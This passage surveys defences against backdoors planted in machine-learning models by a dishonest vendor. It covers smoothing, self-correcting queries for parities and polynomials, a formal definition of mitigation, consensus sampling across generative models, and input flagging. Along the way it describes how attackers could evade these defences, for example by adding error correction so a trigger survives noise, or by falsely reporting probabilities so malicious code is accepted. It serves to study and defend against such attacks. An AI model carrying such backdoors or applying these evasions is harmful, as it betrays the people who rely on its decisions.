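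### Averaging over noisy copies

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a method called smoothing. Suppose the model h gives each application x a score between −1 and 1, and the bank approves positive scores. The bank makes many copies of the application, adds random noise t to every feature of each copy, and averages the scores:

h̃(x) = E[ h(x + t) ].

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the vendor's key changes x into a nearby x′, the noisy copies of the two applications cover almost the same inputs, so their averages are close:

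|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

This holds for any model with scores in that range, however the vendor built it. The constant e√2 is about 3.8. One inequality in the published proof is false, but the bound is still true, and a direct calculation of how much two bell curves overlap improves the constant to about 0.8.

The guarantee of accuracy, however, assumes that the correct score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between applications, and that applications are spread evenly over some region. Under these assumptions, smoothing a model with d features adds at most 2Lσ√d to its average error. The table uses the improved constant, with 100 features and L = 0.001.

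| Noise σ | Added error, at most | Change that moves the score by at most 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 6.3 |

If an application's smoothed score is below −0.25, no change up to the size in the last column can get it approved. Doubling the noise doubles that size, but it also doubles the accuracy the bank may lose. The bank can measure the actual loss on past applications, so it can try smoothing without knowing L. About 1,100 runs of the model are enough to estimate one average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, however many features there are.

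A vendor who knows σ can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes and add error correction so that the trigger survives the noise. The bank would then have to notice the larger changes in some other way.

Smoothing also gives similar applications similar scores, but it doesn't make those scores correct. A vendor could keep a secret list of favoured people and have the model approve every application close to one of theirs. The noisy copies would all get the same wrong answer, and the affected region could be too small to show up in an accuracy test.

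### Asking about random inputs instead

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* avoids this problem by querying the model at random points, most of them far from the application. The idea comes from work around 1990 on programs that correct their own errors. The simplest case uses strings of bits.

Suppose the true function f looks at a fixed set of positions in the string and outputs 1 if they contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Computer scientists call this a parity, and it is a linear function over bits. To add two strings, write 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree. Then for any strings x and r,

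f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r),

because r enters the sum twice and cancels out. For example, let f use the first and third bits, with x = 1011 and r = 0110. Then x + r = 1101, so f(x + r) = 1 and f(r) = 1. Their sum is 0, which is also f(x).

Now suppose the model h is wrong on 1% of all inputs, and an adversary chose which ones. To answer x, the bank tosses a coin for each bit of r and computes h(x + r) + h(r). The string r is equally likely to be any string. So is x + r, because each possible result comes from exactly one r. Each of the two answers is therefore wrong with probability 1%, and their sum is wrong with probability at most 2%. If the bank repeats this with five independent strings and takes the majority, the chance of a wrong decision is at most

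10 · 0.02³ · 0.98² + 5 · 0.02⁴ · 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008%.

This bound holds for every x, including one prepared with the vendor's key. The key helps a customer choose an x on which h is wrong, but the bank doesn't use h(x). The bank draws r after the vendor has fixed the model and the customer has submitted x, so neither can steer the queries towards the 1% of inputs on which h is wrong. The vendor could defeat the vote only by making the model wrong on many more inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. If the bank tests 300 random inputs with known answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

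The bank has to run the model itself, because a vendor who answered the queries over a network could add x + r and r together, recover x, and falsify one of the two answers.

With perfectly labelled examples, the bank wouldn't need the vendor's model, because slightly more than n random examples usually determine a parity on n bits. But if some labels are wrong, cryptographers believe no efficient method can learn the parity from random examples. A model that is right 99% of the time is then valuable even if the bank doesn't trust it.

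### What counts as removal

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* calls a procedure of this kind a mitigator. The mitigator can query the suspect model and draw labelled examples from the population. A global mitigator produces a complete clean model, while a local one produces the answer to a single input, as in the parity example.

The definition of security starts from a distribution of clean models that depends on the population but not on the suspect model. A mitigator is secure if two conditions hold for every suspect model with an error of at most ε₀:

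- The result has an error of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.
- The distribution of results is within a negligible total variation distance of the clean distribution.

An attacker may therefore supply any model that is accurate enough, and their choice of model has almost no effect on the result. For numerical answers, a weaker version of the second condition requires each answer to be within δ of the clean answer, except with negligible probability.

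A model that is clean in this sense can still make mistakes that nobody intended. If the labels come from past decisions that discriminated against one district, the model will reproduce that discrimination.

The bank can check the suspect model's accuracy with random labelled examples. But it also has to assume that the correct answers have a particular mathematical structure, and the theorems' guarantees don't hold if that assumption is false.

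### The functions covered

The next table lists the four main theorems. All four assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, over all n-bit strings in the first row and over an n-dimensional convex region in the others. A larger security parameter s makes failure less likely.

| Correct answers are close to | Output | Labelled examples | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| a sum of parities with large weights | whole model | order of (s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀)) | polynomial in n, 1/τ and s |
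| a linear function | one answer | none | up to 640s |
| a linear function plus harmless noise | one answer | s | 2s |
| a polynomial of degree k | one answer | none | (k + 1)s |

The first theorem uses the fact that every function on bits is a weighted sum of parities. It requires each weight in the true function to be either zero or at least τ in size. If the suspect model is accurate enough, its weights differ from the true ones by at most τ/3. The model's weights are therefore at most τ/3 in size where the true weight is zero and at least 2τ/3 elsewhere, so an algorithm that searches for large weights finds exactly the parities in the true function, whichever model the vendor supplied. The mitigator then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from labelled examples.

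This requires a very accurate model. A decision tree with three yes-or-no questions has τ = 1/4, so the suspect model can be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, or about 0.04%. With ten questions, the limit is about one input in 38 million. Real loan models are wrong far more often, partly because nobody can predict repayment that well.

For linear functions of ordinary numbers, adding a random r could produce a point outside the region where the model is accurate. The mitigator instead picks a random point and draws a line from the input x to it. It chooses a second point on that line so that this point, taken alone, is also evenly distributed over the region. A linear function's values at two points determine its values along the whole line, so the mitigator can calculate the value at x. It repeats this many times and takes the median.

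In many dimensions, the two points tend to be far from x and close to each other, which magnifies small errors. The theorem allows for errors to grow by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of features. With 20 features, an answer accurate to within 0.1 requires a model accurate to within 0.00025 on at least 99% of inputs.

The method in the third theorem reduces this growth by comparing the model with s labelled examples and subtracting any consistent bias. An attacker can still make the answers more variable but can't shift their average. A bank with plenty of labelled data gains little from either linear theorem, since it could fit a linear function directly.

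For polynomials of degree k in n features, the factor is 4(80nk²)^k, or about 160 million for 20 features and degree 2. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that the factor must grow in roughly this way, as a power of n that rises with the degree, if the answer has to be close to the true polynomial.

### Why this does not extend to language models

Self-correcting a language model would require a rule for working out the right reply to one prompt from the model's replies to other, random prompts. For parities, that rule is addition. Nobody knows a similar rule for summarising a contract or writing a program. Most random strings of words are also nonsense, and a model's accuracy on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how well it replies to nonsense. Many prompts also have more than one good reply.

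Some such structure is necessary. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* considers true functions whose answers are completely random, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. For these functions, if a black-box mitigator uses a certain number of examples and queries, ordinary training on a similar number of examples could do the same job. The paper leaves open whether common kinds of real data have a useful structure, and whether access to the weights would help.

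### Relying on agreement among models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the assumption about the true function with an assumption about the suppliers. A client obtains k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. For each prompt, it follows these steps:

1. Choose one model at random and have it write a reply.
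2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would write that reply.
3. Accept the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the reply fails, start again, and give no answer after R failures.

Suppose there are three models and two are safe. On a certain prompt, the third writes a particular piece of malicious code with probability 90%, and each of the others writes it with probability one in a million. The chance that the code gets through in any one round is the average of the two lowest probabilities, or one in a million. Over ten rounds, the chance is at most ten in a million. In general, the risk of an unsafe reply over R rounds is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

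An attacker would therefore have to plant the same backdoor in two of the three models. The unsafe models may behave in any way, and a follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), likewise assumes that an adversary fully controls them.

The price is that the client sometimes gets no answer. Let Z be the chance that a round produces an accepted reply, which depends on how far the models' probabilities overlap. The chance of no answer is

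(1 − Z)^R.

With ten rounds, this is about 3% if Z is 30%, but about 90% if Z is 1%. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Models overlap more easily when the reply is a single word, such as "approve" or "refuse", than when it is a page of code.

The client must also calculate the probabilities itself. If the third model's owner falsely reported a probability of zero for the malicious code, the two lowest probabilities would be zero and one in a million, and the formula would accept the code 75% of the time.

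### Flagging an input or recomputing the answer

A client mainly wants safe decisions, but a regulator may want evidence against the vendor, and removing hidden behaviour provides little of it. If h(x) differs from the self-corrected answer, h is almost certainly wrong on x. But an honest model with a 1% error rate is also wrong on some inputs, so an error alone does not show that the vendor hid behaviour in the model.

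Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, compare mitigation with detecting suspicious inputs rather than suspicious models. In their setting, a defender trains a model and publishes it with a rule for flagging inputs, but keeps part of the rule secret. An attacker then sends a batch of inputs. The defender succeeds if the model answers most of them correctly or the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs.

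For classification, they prove that every task that is easy enough to learn has either such a defence or an attack that works against every defender. The winning side may need roughly the square of its opponent's computing power, for example 10^12 operations against 10^6. The guarantees are also weak. With one choice of settings, the attack makes every defender wrong at least 10% of the time, while the defence either keeps the error rate to at most 25% or changes the flagging rate by as little as 0.005 percentage points.

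For tasks with many valid answers, recomputing answers can work even when flagging inputs does not. Gluch and colleagues construct such a task. Under several cryptographic assumptions, a defender limited to about K training examples cannot publish a safe model for it, even with a rule for flagging inputs. A defender can resist the attack if they can also draw about √K new examples after seeing the attacker's inputs (about a thousand if K is a million, ignoring constants). Both defenders flag inputs in the same way, so the advantage comes entirely from recomputing the answers.

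Smoothing, self-correction and consensus sampling are also applied after the input arrives. But the task in this proof is artificial, and the defender trains the model honestly, so the result doesn't show that a bank could protect itself this way when using a model from a dishonest vendor.
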